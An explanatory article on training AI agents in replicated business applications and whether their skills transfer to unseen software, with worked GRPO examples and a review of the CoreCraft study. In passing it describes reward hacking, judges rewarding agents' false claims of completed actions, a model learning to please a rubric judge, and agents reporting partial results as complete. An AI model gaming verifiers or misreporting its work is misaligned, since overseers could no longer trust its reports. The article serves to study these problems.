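# Do AI agents trained on replicas of business software learn to use software they have not seen?

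## Replicated business applications and the question of transfer

An AI agent is a program, built around a large language model, that carries out tasks in other software. Given a request in ordinary language, it clicks, types or calls a function, reads the result, and repeats these steps until it stops. Companies that develop agents want them to do office work, such as correcting a customer's record, reassigning a bug report or answering a complaint. To teach them this work, the companies increasingly use replicas, which are working copies of business applications, each with its own database that the developer can reset after every attempt. An environment is a replica, or any other simulated setting, in which an agent acts and sees the results. An agent's catalogue is the set of environments it trains on.

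Any catalogue of replicas covers only a small part of the software that companies run, so much depends on transfer, meaning the change, up or down, in an agent's performance in a setting on which it did not train. Opinion in the trade is divided, and the claims cited here come without measurements. The Star's *Silicon Valley builds Amazon and Gmail copycats to train AI agents* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report, assumes that a system that learns to use a replica of United Airlines' website can use the real one too. Yet in the same article Robert Farlow, whose startup Plato builds replicas, speaks of automating jobs by copying "all the software and websites that people use". Such a large undertaking would be unnecessary if skills transferred freely. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, a newsletter article on the trade in training data, says the learning is often specific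 to one domain and gives this as the reason developers buy so many environments.

### Why the real software will not do

Most of the important work happens behind a login, in email, banking, health records and companies' internal consoles. Pandya, Gupta and colleagues explain in *Echoverse*, a Microsoft Research paper, that an agent cannot train directly in these applications because every attempt changes a live account. A message the agent sends by mistake reaches a real person. Training also requires repeating the same task under the same conditions thousands of times, but a ticket the agent closes stays closed, so the next attempt starts from a different state and cannot be fairly compared with the first.

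Websites without a login are also hard to train agents on. Amazon, Airbnb and others often block automated visitors, particularly those that repeat one task. Div Garg, whose company AGI built the United replica, told the New York Times that he wants thousands of agents to explore a site at once, but that "if you do that on a real website, you will get blocked." Pages also change as owners redesign them and update listings, and as dates pass.

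Grading is a less obvious obstacle. An agent's developer cannot inspect the database of another company's product, and so has to infer from screenshots whether the agent did the task, usually with a second model as judge. Pandya and colleagues describe the typical error, in which the judge accepts the agent's confident claim to have completed an action that never took effect. Some of these errors are tolerable in a benchmark average but not in training, where they reward the agent for false claims.

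The developer of a replica owns its database and can copy it, damage it, restore it and check it for the outcome. Some environments include much more than a single application. WOWO, citing an article in The Atlantic, reports that the data company Turing invented a pillow manufacturer called Cirrus Sleep, with financial records, internal emails and performance reviews. *RL Environments*, a catalogue page from the vendor Scale AI, lists four enterprise environments with more than 2,000 tasks in total. One of the businesses is a mobile game studio with ten software systems.

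### Who builds catalogues and who buys them

Startups such as AGI, Plato and Matrices mainly make replicas, and the large AI companies pay them for the work. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI laboratories for Epoch AI's newsletter, found that older suppliers of human-labelled data (Mercor, Surge, Handshake, Turing) now sell environments too, and that the laboratories also build their own. The market is consolidating and attracting capital. Mercor bought the environment builder Deeptune in July 2026 (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). In the same week, Dina (2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*) reported that Bespoke Labs had raised $40 million and that its backers included insiders from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Firm figures for spending are scarce. The Information reported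 in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year, but this does not show how much it went on to spend. Mercor took $614 million in gross revenue in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from makers of foundation models, according to documents reported by Weinberg and Hornstein (*Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*), but that sum covers all of Mercor's data work, not just environments.

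Catalogues differ greatly in size and probably in quality. The news site ForkLog reports that Turing has more than 1,000 environments, including copies of Airbnb, Zendesk and Microsoft Excel. One laboratory researcher complained to Barber and Denain that many people just have a model generate a buggy website, which is useless for training. Defects can also hurt transfer. If a button does nothing in the replica, an agent may learn to avoid it, even though it works in the real product.

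### Environment, task and verifier

Pandya and colleagues define an environment as a tuple (S, A, T, O, D₀). S is the set of possible states, where a state is the content of the application's database, not the picture on the screen. A is the set of actions open to the agent. T is the transition rule, by which the application's own server code determines the next state from the current state and the action. O stands for the observations, which are what the agent sees of a state, and D₀ is the starting database. Because the state is the database, the developer resets the environment by restoring D₀ and finds out what an agent did by comparing the final database with D₀.

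A task adds a goal, stated in ordinary words, and a reference, which is the outcome that counts as success. A verifier is the program or model that decides whether the agent reached that outcome. People in the field use these terms loosely, and some call the whole package, including the task and verifier, an environment.

For example, a replica of a ticket tracker might hold a few hundred bug reports, and the agent might receive the request "Assign the oldest unassigned payments bug to Dana Ortiz and set its priority to High."

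1. The author of the task runs a query on D₀ to find out which ticket this is. The query returns PAY-118. The author stores the reference: in that row, the assignee must change from empty to Dana Ortiz and the priority from Medium to High. The agent never sees this.
2. The training system makes a fresh copy of D₀ and passes the request to the agent.
3. The agent opens the payments project, filters for bugs without an assignee, sorts them by date, opens PAY-118, fills in the two fields, presses Save and stops.
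4. The verifier compares the final database with D₀, finds both required changes in the right row, and returns a pass. The system deletes the copy, and the next attempt starts from D₀ again.

Suppose the agent sorts the list the wrong way round and edits the newest ticket. The verifier finds no change in PAY-118 and fails the attempt. Or suppose the agent fills in both fields correctly but doesn't press Save. The last screenshot looks right, and a judge relying only on that screenshot might well pass the attempt, but the database has not changed.

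It is harder to grade an agent that does everything correctly but also closes three unrelated tickets. The verifier of Pandya and colleagues tolerates changes beyond the required ones, so an agent that stars an email while marking it as read does not lose the point. The agent that closed the tickets would not lose it either. A stricter verifier would catch the closed tickets but would also fail some harmless attempts. Whoever writes the verifier decides how strict to make it, and that decision affects what the agent learns.

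When a request asks for information, such as the number of open payments bugs, the verifier compares the agent's answer with one that the task's author read from the database. When a request asks for both an answer and a change, Pandya and colleagues use the lower of the two scores. A language model makes the final comparison, so $288 can count as a match for $287.62. They give the model only the outcome and the reference, not the agent's account of its work.

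The people Barber and Denain interviewed considered robustness against reward hacking the most important mark of quality. Reward hacking is when a model gets a high score without doing the task. It also matters for transfer, because a trick that satisfies one replica's verifier is useless in an application with no such verifier.

### Two ways to train and two ways to act

A trajectory is the record of one attempt at a task, including everything the agent saw and did. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate trajectories. Usually a stronger model attempts the tasks first, and the verifier discards its failures. The developer then trains the weaker model on the remaining trajectories to predict the action the stronger model took at each step. The weaker model can learn from a single good trajectory per task, so SFT is practical where good examples are easy to produce but a reliable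 verifier is not. Its weakness is that the examples are too clean. Pandya and colleagues observe that an agent never learns from a flawless demonstration how to recover from a mistake or when to stop.

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model tries the same task several times from the same starting database, the verifier scores each attempt, and training makes the actions in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. If three of eight attempts at the payments ticket pass, training favours whatever those three had in common and the other five lacked, perhaps sorting by date or clicking Save. GRPO, a common RL method, scores each attempt against the average of its group, so if all eight pass or all eight fail, there is no difference to train on. Developers therefore look for tasks that a model solves sometimes. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%,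 or one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

Both methods work with either a tool interface or a graphical interface. With a tool interface, the agent calls named functions and receives text. One call might list the unassigned payments bugs, and another might set the priority of PAY-118. With a graphical interface, the agent receives screenshots and responds with mouse and keyboard, so it also has to find the filter menu and notice that the list continues below the screen. Some web environments fall between the two and give the agent a structured text version of the page, from which it picks an element to click.

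One replica can offer several interfaces. Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, a talk from a venture investor, describes copies of Salesforce, ServiceNow and Microsoft 365 that agents use through function calls, a command line or a screen. Because the database and the verifier can stay the same, a researcher can change only the interface and measure the effect.

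### Counting successes

An agent may solve a task on one try and fail it on the next, so researchers report success in more than one way. Pass@1 is the average share of tasks the agent solves in a single try. Pass@3 is the share it solves in at least one of three tries, and Pass^3 is the share it solves in all three.

An agent might try four tasks three times each and solve task A three times, task B twice, task C once and task D never. Six of the twelve tries succeed, so Pass@1 is 50%. The agent solves three of the four tasks at least once, so Pass@3 is 75%. It solves only task A every time, so Pass^3 is 25%. A second agent that always solves A and B and never solves C or D would score 50% on all three measures. Its average is the same, but an office could let it do tasks like A and B unsupervised.

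If each try at a task succeeds independently with probability *p*, the three measures for that task are *p*, 1 − (1 − *p*)³ and *p*³. At *p* = 0.5, they are 50%, 87.5% and 12.5%. If training raises Pass@1 on an unfamiliar application but not Pass@3, the agent has mostly become more reliable at tasks it could already sometimes do. A clear rise in Pass@3 is better evidence that it can do new tasks, although an agent can fail three times in a row at a task it can sometimes do.

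### Four distances of transfer

The word "transfer" is used for results that differ greatly in significance. Suppose a developer trains an agent, using only tool calls, on replicas of Salesforce, which stores a company's customer and sales records, and Jira, which software teams use to track bugs and other work. The developer leaves out a replica of Zendesk, a help desk for customers' questions and complaints. Tests of the agent can then fall at four distances from its training.

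| Distance | What is new to the agent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New task in a trained application | The request, perhaps the data | An unfamiliar request in the Jira-like replica |
| New application of a trained kind | The product's layout, names and rules | Another company's ticket tracker |
| New kind of application | The work itself and the concepts behind it | The Zendesk-like help desk |
| New interface | The way of seeing and acting | The Jira-like replica by screenshot and mouse |

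Even a new task in a familiar application can be hard. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026), the maintainers of OpenEnv, a common format for environments, report a result from Turing's simulated calendar. In the same application, agents succeeded about 90% of the time when a task gave the exact identifier of each calendar, but about 40% when the same task described the calendars in ordinary language.

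The real Salesforce has features that its replica lacks, and its data and layout change over time. It is therefore best to treat it as a new application, though of a kind that an agent trained on the replica has already seen. The transfer from the replica to the real product is small, but it matters a good deal to a company that wants to use the agent, and a test inside the replica does not measure it.

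Whether an application counts as a new kind is a matter of judgement. A help-desk ticket has a status, a priority, an assignee and a thread of comments, much like a bug report in Jira, and it belongs to a customer, much like a record in Salesforce. Our agent could therefore apply much of what it learned on the Jira and Salesforce replicas to the Zendesk-like one. A payroll system would be a harder test because it has less in common with those two replicas, though both it and the Zendesk-like replica would count as new kinds of application.

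A test can also combine a new interface with any of the other kinds of distance from training. If the agent fails on the Zendesk-like replica while using screenshots and a mouse, the failure alone does not show whether the cause was the unfamiliar help desk software or the unfamiliar interface.

Strictly, a held-out application is one that contributed no tasks, trajectories or other data to training. Holding back a few tasks from an application used in training tests only the nearest form of transfer, to new tasks in the same software. The model may also know something about a held-out application already, since it was very likely trained on public manuals and forum posts about Salesforce, Jira and Zendesk before its training as an agent began. A score of 60% on a held-out help desk application therefore means little without a baseline from the same model on the same tasks without the replica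 training. The training helped if that baseline is 45% and did harm if it is 65%.

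## How training in a few applications could teach general skill or local habits

If training on replicas raises a model's score on a held-out help desk application from 45% to 60%, the gain alone does not show what the model learned. The three possible explanations have very different consequences for a company whose software is not in the catalogue.

Training in a few applications could teach an agent three kinds of things. The first is general skill, which works in many kinds of software, such as finding the right record before editing it, reading an error message and trying something else, or confirming that a change took effect. The second is an app-specific habit, which works because of some feature of the training applications and fails where that feature is absent. For example, an agent might learn to click the bottom right corner of every form because Save is always there in the applications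 it trained on. The third is format learning, or getting better at the mechanics of acting, such as writing a function call with valid syntax, naming a page element in the right notation, or stopping when the work is finished. Format learning helps in every application that uses the same format, but it teaches an agent nothing about customer records or tickets.

One training run probably produces some of each. Still, the explanations predict different patterns at the four distances of transfer.

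| Distance | If the agent learned general skill | If it learned app-specific habits | If it learned the format |
|---|---|---|---|
| New task in a trained application | Gain | Gain | Gain |
| New application of a trained kind | Gain, perhaps smaller | Gain only where the new product shares the feature; otherwise none, or a loss | Gain of about the same size |
| New kind of application | Smaller gain, from procedures that both kinds of work need | None, or a loss | Gain of about the same size |
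| New interface | Some gain, in planning and checking | None, or a loss | None, or a loss, because the format is new |

All three explanations predict a gain on new tasks in a trained application, so testing on those tasks cannot distinguish between them. Any gain from learning the call format also depends on the model, and will be small if the model rarely wrote malformed calls before training.

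*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a possible case of a local habit. Xi and colleagues trained small language models by reinforcement learning in one text-based environment at a time. One environment, a grid world called BabyAI, gives the agent a list of valid actions at every step. WebShop, a simulated online store, does not. After training in BabyAI, a 7-billion-parameter model's score in WebShop fell from 28.59 to 10.25. Xi and colleagues attribute the fall to the model's dependence on the list. That is plausible, but they did not retrain the model without the list. The list is also very unlikely to be the full explanation, because a 3-billion-parameter model with the same training improved in WebShop, from 15.30 to 28.36.

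### Telling the explanations apart

The most direct comparison is between the trained and untrained models on an application left out of training. Habits tied to the training applications should not help there unless the new application shares the features behind them. A gain over the untrained model therefore suggests general skill or format learning, but does not show which.

Another way to test this is to keep the tasks and data the same and change only the design of the site. In *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six designs modelled on different periods of the web. The designs differ in looks, page code and some workflows, such as how search works. Before training, a small model, Qwen-3 4B, solved 22.0% of the tasks on the oldest design and 18.8% on the fifth. Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations from the oldest design alone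 raised its score there to 23.0% but roughly halved its score on the fifth, to 9.7%. With demonstrations from five designs, the model scored 29.7% on the sixth, which it had not seen in training, up from 23.0% before training.

The drop on the fifth design looks very much like local habit, since only the pages had changed. The gain on the sixth is harder to interpret because each design supplied its own demonstrations, so the model trained on five designs had about five times as many examples. Ishmam and Marino found that more examples alone raised scores under their training method.

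Researchers who test a trained agent on a changed layout also need to test the untrained model on it, to find out how much of any fall in success is due to training. *OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested seven existing agents, without training them further, on fifteen simple tasks, such as adding an item to a to-do list, in six small applications whose appearance and text could be altered. The average success of one model, Kimi-VL-3B, ranged from 63% in one version of the applications to 4% in another. An agent that fails after a redesign may therefore have had that weakness before it was trained on any replica.

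Neither comparison separates general skill with software from format learning. To separate them, a researcher needs a control model: a copy of the same base model trained for as long, by the same method and in the same action format, but on environments unrelated to office work, such as puzzles or household games. If the control scores 55% on the help desk, the unrelated training accounts for ten of the fifteen points and the replicas for only five. Those ten points may not all come from format learning, because puzzles can also teach planning. Counting malformed actions before and after training would help show how much of the gain is format learning.

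In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one model for 150 steps each in WebShop, a box-pushing puzzle, a simulated household or a simulated laboratory. They then tested each copy in the environments it had not trained in. Because every copy trained for the same number of steps, a difference between two copies' scores in the same test environment comes from where they trained.

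### How reinforcement learning can reward a habit

An agent can pick up a local habit even when the verifier makes no mistakes. When GRPO compares an attempt with its group, the result is a number called the advantage. If *R*ᵢ is the reward of attempt *i* in a group of *n*, its advantage is:

*A*ᵢ = *R*ᵢ − (*R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*ₙ)/*n*

Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, with a stronger effect the further the advantage is from zero. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, gives every token of an answer the same advantage. Liu and colleagues likewise give all the actions in an attempt the same value, so the advantage doesn't show which step mattered.

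In an invented example, a replica of a ticket tracker shows ten records per page, and none of its lists is longer than ten. The agent's task is to count the open payments bugs. There are exactly ten. The agent makes eight attempts. In four, it reads the first page and answers. In the other four, it first checks for more pages, and in one of these it runs out of turns before answering.

| What the agent did | Attempts | Reward | Advantage |
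|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped at the first page | 4 | 1 | +0.125 |
| Checked for more pages, then answered | 3 | 1 | +0.125 |
| Checked for more pages and ran out of turns | 1 | 0 | −0.875 |

Seven of the eight attempts pass, so the group's average score is 0.875. The attempts that stop early have an average advantage of +0.125, while those that check have an average advantage of (3 × 0.125 − 0.875)/4, or −0.125. The update therefore makes stopping early more likely and checking less likely, although checking is the better practice almost everywhere else.

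Over many such groups, the agent checks less and less often. Once all eight attempts stop early and pass, every advantage is zero, so training in this replica can't undo the habit. In an application with 25 open bugs, the agent then reads ten and answers "ten". *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models already make this kind of error in a simulated company whose search tool returned at most ten results.

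The example assumes that checking can make an attempt run out of turns. If no attempt did, all eight would pass and the agent would learn nothing either way. But extra steps are usually a disadvantage, since developers cap the number of turns, and training tends to shorten attempts. In one of Xi and colleagues' BabyAI runs, the average attempt fell from 10.76 turns to 4.19 while the success rate rose. Shorter attempts are efficient in BabyAI, but when Xi and colleagues sorted their trained agents' failures, more than a tenth in every setting involved overconfidence, with agents neglecting to verify their work.

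The formula above is simplified. The original in *DeepSeekMath* also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In this group the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the division roughly triples the advantages, compared with doubling them in a group that splits four to four. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes this as a bias towards tasks where almost all attempts succeed or almost all fail. The task in this example is one of them, since its only failure was a careful attempt that ran out of time. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed dropping the division, which weakens the push towards the habit but does not change its direction.

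Longer lists would push training toward checking. Suppose the catalogue also includes a tracker with 25 open bugs, and the attempts split as before. The four that stop early now fail, and three of the four that check still pass. The average reward is 0.375. Relative to that average, stopping early averages −0.375 and checking +0.375. Each long-list task pushes three times as hard against stopping early as a short-list task pushes for it. Without the division, training favors checking overall once long lists make up more than a quarter of the tasks. With the division, the threshold is about a third.

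That threshold assumes the agent treats all lists alike. It could do better by checking for more records only when the first page is full, because a page with only six records is the last one. This rule would work in most software, but the agent could not have learned it from the first tracker, where a full page never meant there were more records.

### Why a varied catalogue helps

A bigger catalogue is more likely to include an application where a local habit fails. If, for example, 80% of all applications put a Save button at the bottom of each form, and a developer picks *k* applications at random to copy, the probability that all of them do so is 0.8^*k*. That is 33% for five replicas, 11% for ten and about 1% for twenty. When every replica has the button there, no training task penalises an agent for relying on its position.

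Applications have many features of this kind. If there are a hundred, an average of eleven will hold in every replica in a catalogue of ten, and about one will in a catalogue of twenty. So even a fairly large catalogue may leave an agent with a habit or two that no training task contradicts. A single exception may also come up too rarely to outweigh the tasks that reward the habit, as the ticket example shows.

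The calculation also assumes independent draws, but replicas made by one team or one code generator are not independent. A team reuses its own components, so if a table in its ticket tracker displays ten rows, the one in its help desk probably does too. One script may fill every database with the same tidy data. Replicas written by a language model share the features that model usually gives a ticket tracker. If twenty replicas come from four teams, and each team builds the feature into all its products or none, the probability that all twenty have it is 0.8⁴, or 41%, rather than 1%. If one generator builds them all the same way, the probability stays at 80% however many replicas there are.

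In *SoftwareGym*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used coding agents to write 182 desktop applications for training. They report that, without constraints, the coding agents often produced similar layouts for software in the same category. To prevent this, they required any two variants of an application to differ in at least two aspects of layout. They also represented each design as a tree of windows, panels and controls, and regenerated the least distinct design if any two trees were too similar. These rules vary the layout, but the coding agents all ran the same model and wrote every application in the same interface framework. An agent trained on these applications may still learn what they have in common, such as how a date picker or an error dialog behaves, as a general rule.

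A developer can also add variety inside a single environment. Liu and colleagues inserted short, irrelevant text into what the agent saw in about half of the training attempts, without changing the tasks or rewards. One of their starting models solved 21.9% of the household tasks. It solved 17.0% after training in WebShop and 25.8% after the same training with the irrelevant text. Presumably, the agent could not rely on the usual form of its observations and had to learn to search them for what mattered. The size of the effect varied a good deal between training environments, and a few scores went down.

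### What the model knew before training

The argument so far leaves out what the agent learned about software before it was trained on the catalogue. A pretrained model can explain, for example, that long lists have several pages. Replica training may mostly strengthen general procedures that the model already has. If so, a few replicas could be enough, and their resemblance to the software a company uses would matter less.

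Some evidence for this view comes from mathematics. *DeepSeekMath* compared a 7-billion-parameter model before and after GRPO by sampling many answers to each problem. After training, the most common answer was right more often, but the share of problems with at least one right answer among the samples did not rise. The paper suggests that training made the model favour correct answers it could already produce, rather than giving it new abilities. If agent training works the same way, an agent that starts checking for further pages after training is using a procedure it learned in pretraining, and there is no obvious reason for it to use that procedure only in the replica.

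But stopping at the first page is also something the model already does. Training favours the existing behaviours that earn reward in the catalogue, whether they work everywhere or only there. Prior knowledge makes fast transfer possible, but the model can learn a bad shortcut just as quickly. The mathematics result is also weak evidence about agents, because it concerns single written answers from one small model. *DeepSeekMath* itself suggests that the result may be due to how it chose questions and sampled answers.

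### An older result from video games

Researchers studied the same problem in games before language-model agents existed. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of sixteen simple video games in which a program generates each level. The researchers trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and tested them on new ones. In almost every game, agents trained on small sets did much worse on new levels than on their training levels, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. In another experiment, agents trained on levels that always came in the same order. They became competent at the first several levels, but testing them in a random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) still described significant gaps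 between performance on training and test levels in all sixteen games.

Procgen shows that a high training score can come from memorised responses. Its figure of 10,000 levels does not apply to agents built on large pretrained models, because the Procgen agents were small neural networks that learned each game from 64-by-64-pixel images, with no knowledge of language or other games. Cobbe and colleagues found that larger networks generalised better, which suggests that a large pretrained model should need less variety in training, but it doesn't show how much less.

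Levels of one game are also more like tasks in one ticket tracker than like separate applications, because they share rules and controls. An agent that needed thousands of levels still faced only the nearest of the four distances, and Cobbe and colleagues did not test whether training on one game helped with another. For software, their result suggests that a developer should vary the tasks and data within each replica as well as add more replicas.

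### How a held-out test can mislead

Held-out tests differ in what they hold out. The most common weakness is a random split of tasks within one application, which tests only whether an agent can do new tasks in software it trained on. Mehta and colleagues split the tasks of their simulated company this way, with 1,000 for training and 150 for testing, though they also ran outside benchmarks.

Shared templates further weaken the split between training and test tasks. If a task author writes "Assign the oldest unassigned [team] bug to [person]" and fills the gaps in a few hundred ways, both sets contain essentially the same task. Ishmam and Marino wrote their tasks by hand because templates tend to produce redundant variations. Seed data, the records a developer first loads into a replica, can also leak between applications. If one script fills both the ticket tracker and the held-out help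 desk, Dana Ortiz may have the same user number in both, and an agent that remembers the number will pass without looking her up.

Transfer can look much larger than it is when the base model is unfamiliar with the action format. Before training, Llama-3.1 8B solved at most 1% of Ishmam and Marino's tasks on any design. After training on the oldest design alone, it solved 18.1% of tasks on that design and between 7.1% and 17.8% on the five it had not seen. Much of this gain probably came from learning how to act at all, because Qwen-3 4B, which could already do some of the tasks, mostly got worse on unseen designs after the same training. Liu and colleagues saw a similar jump in WebShop, where Llama-3.1 8B went from near zero to 34.4% after 20 steps of reinforcement learning. They then used the improved model as the starting point for later experiments. Other researchers could likewise give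 a model a short warm-up in the format before measuring its baseline.

Finally, many tests have too few tasks. With 100 independent tasks and a true success rate of 50%, the standard error of a score is 5 percentage points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 7 points, or somewhat less if both models attempt the same tasks, so a gain of 6 points could easily be due to chance. Scores also vary between runs on the same tasks. *LegoEnv* (2026) ran each of two models four times on two tool-use benchmarks. The standard deviations of the models' scores were 2.6 and 3.4 points on MCP-Mark, and 0.4 and 0.5 on BFCL v4. Averaging repeated runs reduces this noise, but not the error that comes from the particular choice of tasks.

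The number of applications matters at least as much. A thousand tasks in one held-out help desk application measure an agent's performance there precisely, but they provide only one observation of how it copes with unfamiliar software. A hundred tasks spread over twenty independently built applications would give much better evidence of transfer, though a less precise score for each application.

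## Training through tool calls in simulated companies, tested on outside benchmarks

To test whether an agent learns more than the habits of one company's software, Mehta and colleagues, who all work for the data company Surge AI, trained a model through a tool interface in CoreCraft, a simulated company they built. They then scored it on three benchmarks from other developers, where knowing only those habits would not improve its results.

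CoreCraft is a fictional online shop for PC parts, where the agent works in customer support. The company's records cover more than 2,500 entities of 14 types, including customers, orders, warranty policies, promotions and rules for which components fit together. A customer's question can involve several of these types. The agent has 23 tools, which it calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to other programs. Some tools search the records and others change them, for example by processing a return. The data also has the faults of real company data, such as conflicting timestamps and incomplete records.

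### Mistakes that training could correct

Without training in CoreCraft, the best of the leading models of early 2026, GPT-5.2, passed only 29.2% of an expanded set of tasks there. Some of the models' mistakes were basic. In one task, GPT-5.2 had to find every order for a certain product in November. The search tool returns at most ten results, and GPT-5.2 set that limit itself in its call. It received ten orders, going back only to 18 November, and reported them as the full list.

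In another task, a customer had a problem with a monitor. GPT-5.2 searched the company's help articles for general advice on monitors and missed the right article. It could have learned which product to search for by looking up the customer's order first. Claude Opus 4.6, when asked for the price of a PC build, added up the prices of the parts without checking whether the shop sold the same configuration ready-made for less.

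These mistakes have little to do with PC parts, so an agent that learned to avoid them in CoreCraft might avoid them in a ticket tracker too. CoreCraft also has the long lists that the ticket tracker in the earlier example lacked, so an agent that stops at the first page loses reward. The failures are evidence of what an agent could learn in CoreCraft, but Mehta and colleagues do not report how often their trained model asked for a second page of results, so we don't know whether it learned to do that.

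### Practice in one company

They trained GLM 4.6, which has 357 billion parameters and uses 32 billion of them at a time. They used GRPO and went through the training tasks once, with the model attempting each task 16 times.

Experts wrote a rubric for each task, listing the points a good answer has to meet. One point might be that the response identifies the power supply as too weak for the graphics card. After each attempt, a second language model checks the final response against the rubric, and the reward is the share of points met. This partial credit makes more tasks useful for training. If none of 16 attempts meets all five points of a rubric, a pass-or-fail reward gives them all the same score, so GRPO has no difference in reward to learn from. With partial credit, an attempt that meets four points earns 0.8 and one that meets two earns 0.4, so the update can favour the better attempt.

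The drawback is that the reward depends on the agent's final response, whereas a database verifier checks what the agent changed. Some rubric points also concern the structure of the response. GLM 4.6 was therefore partly practising how to write responses that the judge scores highly.

After training, GLM 4.6's pass rate on the CoreCraft tasks kept back for testing rose from 25.37% to 36.76%. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion. The trained model scored higher than Claude Opus 4.5 (33.49%) and almost as high as GPT-5.1 (36.86%), but neither of those models had practiced with the company, tools or policies used in the test. GLM 4.6 had trained with all three, so this gain of 11.39 points is the paper's least informative result about how well training carries over to unfamiliar software.

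### Three outside tests

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) tests whether a model can write correct function calls. Mehta and colleagues used two of its categories, simple calls and parallel calls. In the parallel category, the model has to make several calls in a single turn.

τ²-Bench is closer to office work. Barres and Dong (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, describe a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer in conversation. It has three parts: retail, airline and telecom. In the telecom part the customer has tools as well, and the agent must guide the customer in using them. The retail part, the only one for which there is a CoreCraft result, asks the agent to look up records, apply a shop's policies and reply. CoreCraft is also a shop with a support desk, so the retail test is a new application of a trained kind.

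Toolathlon is much less like CoreCraft. According to *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), it covers 32 applications with 604 tools. Its 108 tasks include grading assignments in Canvas, a system for university courses, and managing deployments in Kubernetes, which companies use to run programs on many servers. It grades agents on the results of their actions, so a well-written final message is not enough. When the benchmark was released in October 2025, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 38.6% of the tasks.

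| Test | GLM 4.6 before | After CoreCraft | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL Simple | 91.5% | 93.5% | +2.0 |
| BFCL Parallel | 91.0% | 95.5% | +4.5 |
| τ²-Bench Retail | 68.7% | 76.1% | +7.4 |
| Toolathlon, Pass@1 | 18.8% | 25.6% | +6.8 |
| Toolathlon, Pass@3 | 29.6% | 35.2% | +5.6 |
| Toolathlon, Pass^3 | 9.3% | 17.6% | +8.3 |

The Toolathlon result matters most for transfer because, if it holds up, an agent that had practised only in a simulated PC shop got better at working in quite different kinds of software.

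### How much could be chance

Mehta and colleagues do not give the number of tasks or runs for the retail test. The original version of the benchmark has 115 retail tasks, according to *MUA-RL* (2025), a paper on training agents to deal with users. The 76.1% score is probably an average over several runs, since no whole number of tasks out of 115 gives that percentage.

With 115 tasks and one run of each model, the standard errors of the two scores are 4.3 and 4.0 points. If the models had faced separate sets of tasks, the standard error of the difference would be √(4.3² + 4.0²), or about 5.9 points. They presumably faced the same tasks, which would make it smaller. If the two models got different results on one task in five, it would be about 4.1 points, and averaging over runs would lower it further. The gain of 7.4 points is therefore between 1.3 and perhaps 2 standard errors, which is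 encouraging but could be due to chance.

Toolathlon allows a closer look, because the paper reports three runs and all three measures. Together they determine how many of the 108 tasks the model solved how often:

| Solved in | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| All three runs | 10 tasks | 19 tasks |
| Two runs | 9 | 7 |
| One run | 13 | 12 |
| No run | 76 | 70 |

The largest change is that GLM 4.6 now succeeds every time on nine more tasks. It fails every time on six fewer, but on 108 tasks a difference of that size could easily be luck. So the evidence that it became more dependable is stronger than the evidence that it can now do tasks it couldn't do before.

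A model's score varies from run to run because it solves some tasks only sometimes. There were 22 such tasks before training and 19 after, so I would not expect much difference in stability.

The rise in Pass^3 is better evidence of consistency than the narrower spread between runs, which the paper also treats as a sign of more consistent performance. The spread fell from 2.2 points before training to 0.6 after, but those counts imply a typical spread of about 2.5 points per run before training and 2.3 after, so the narrow spread was mostly luck.

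Pass@1 rose by 6.8 points on these 108 tasks. Random variation between runs gives that gain a standard error of about 2 points, so training very probably did raise the score. It is less certain that training would raise the score on another 108 tasks of the same kind. If we treat the tasks as a sample and the two scores as independent, the standard error is 4.9 points. The true standard error is lower because both models attempted the same tasks, but calculating it would require both models' results on each task.

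All the outside scores rose, which would rarely happen by chance. But Mehta and colleagues report only the part of τ²-Bench that most resembles CoreCraft, and only two categories of BFCL. Results for τ²-Bench's airline and telecom tasks and BFCL's longer tasks would either greatly strengthen the case for transfer or weaken it.

### What caused the gains

Even if the gains are real, the study cannot establish which features of CoreCraft produced them. It has no control model, such as a second copy of GLM 4.6 trained on puzzles or in a carelessly built company, which might have gained five points on Toolathlon or none. It also has no ablation, an experiment that removes one feature at a time to measure its effect. Mehta and colleagues leave this to future work and suggest comparing CoreCraft with versions that have synthetic tasks, simpler rubrics or fewer entities.

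*Corecraft* (Mehta, 2026), an abstract for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, says "We attribute this transfer to three design principles": a world built around varied and difficult tasks, rubrics written by experts, and realistic workflows. The later full paper says "We believe three environment properties are consistent with the observed transfer", which claims much less and fits the evidence better. Its conclusion makes a stronger claim, that the model learned transferable competencies instead of heuristics specific to the environment. Surge AI sells environments, and expert-written tasks and rubrics would set its products apart from cheaper ones. This commercial interest does not make the scores wrong, but it is a reason to want the missing ablation.

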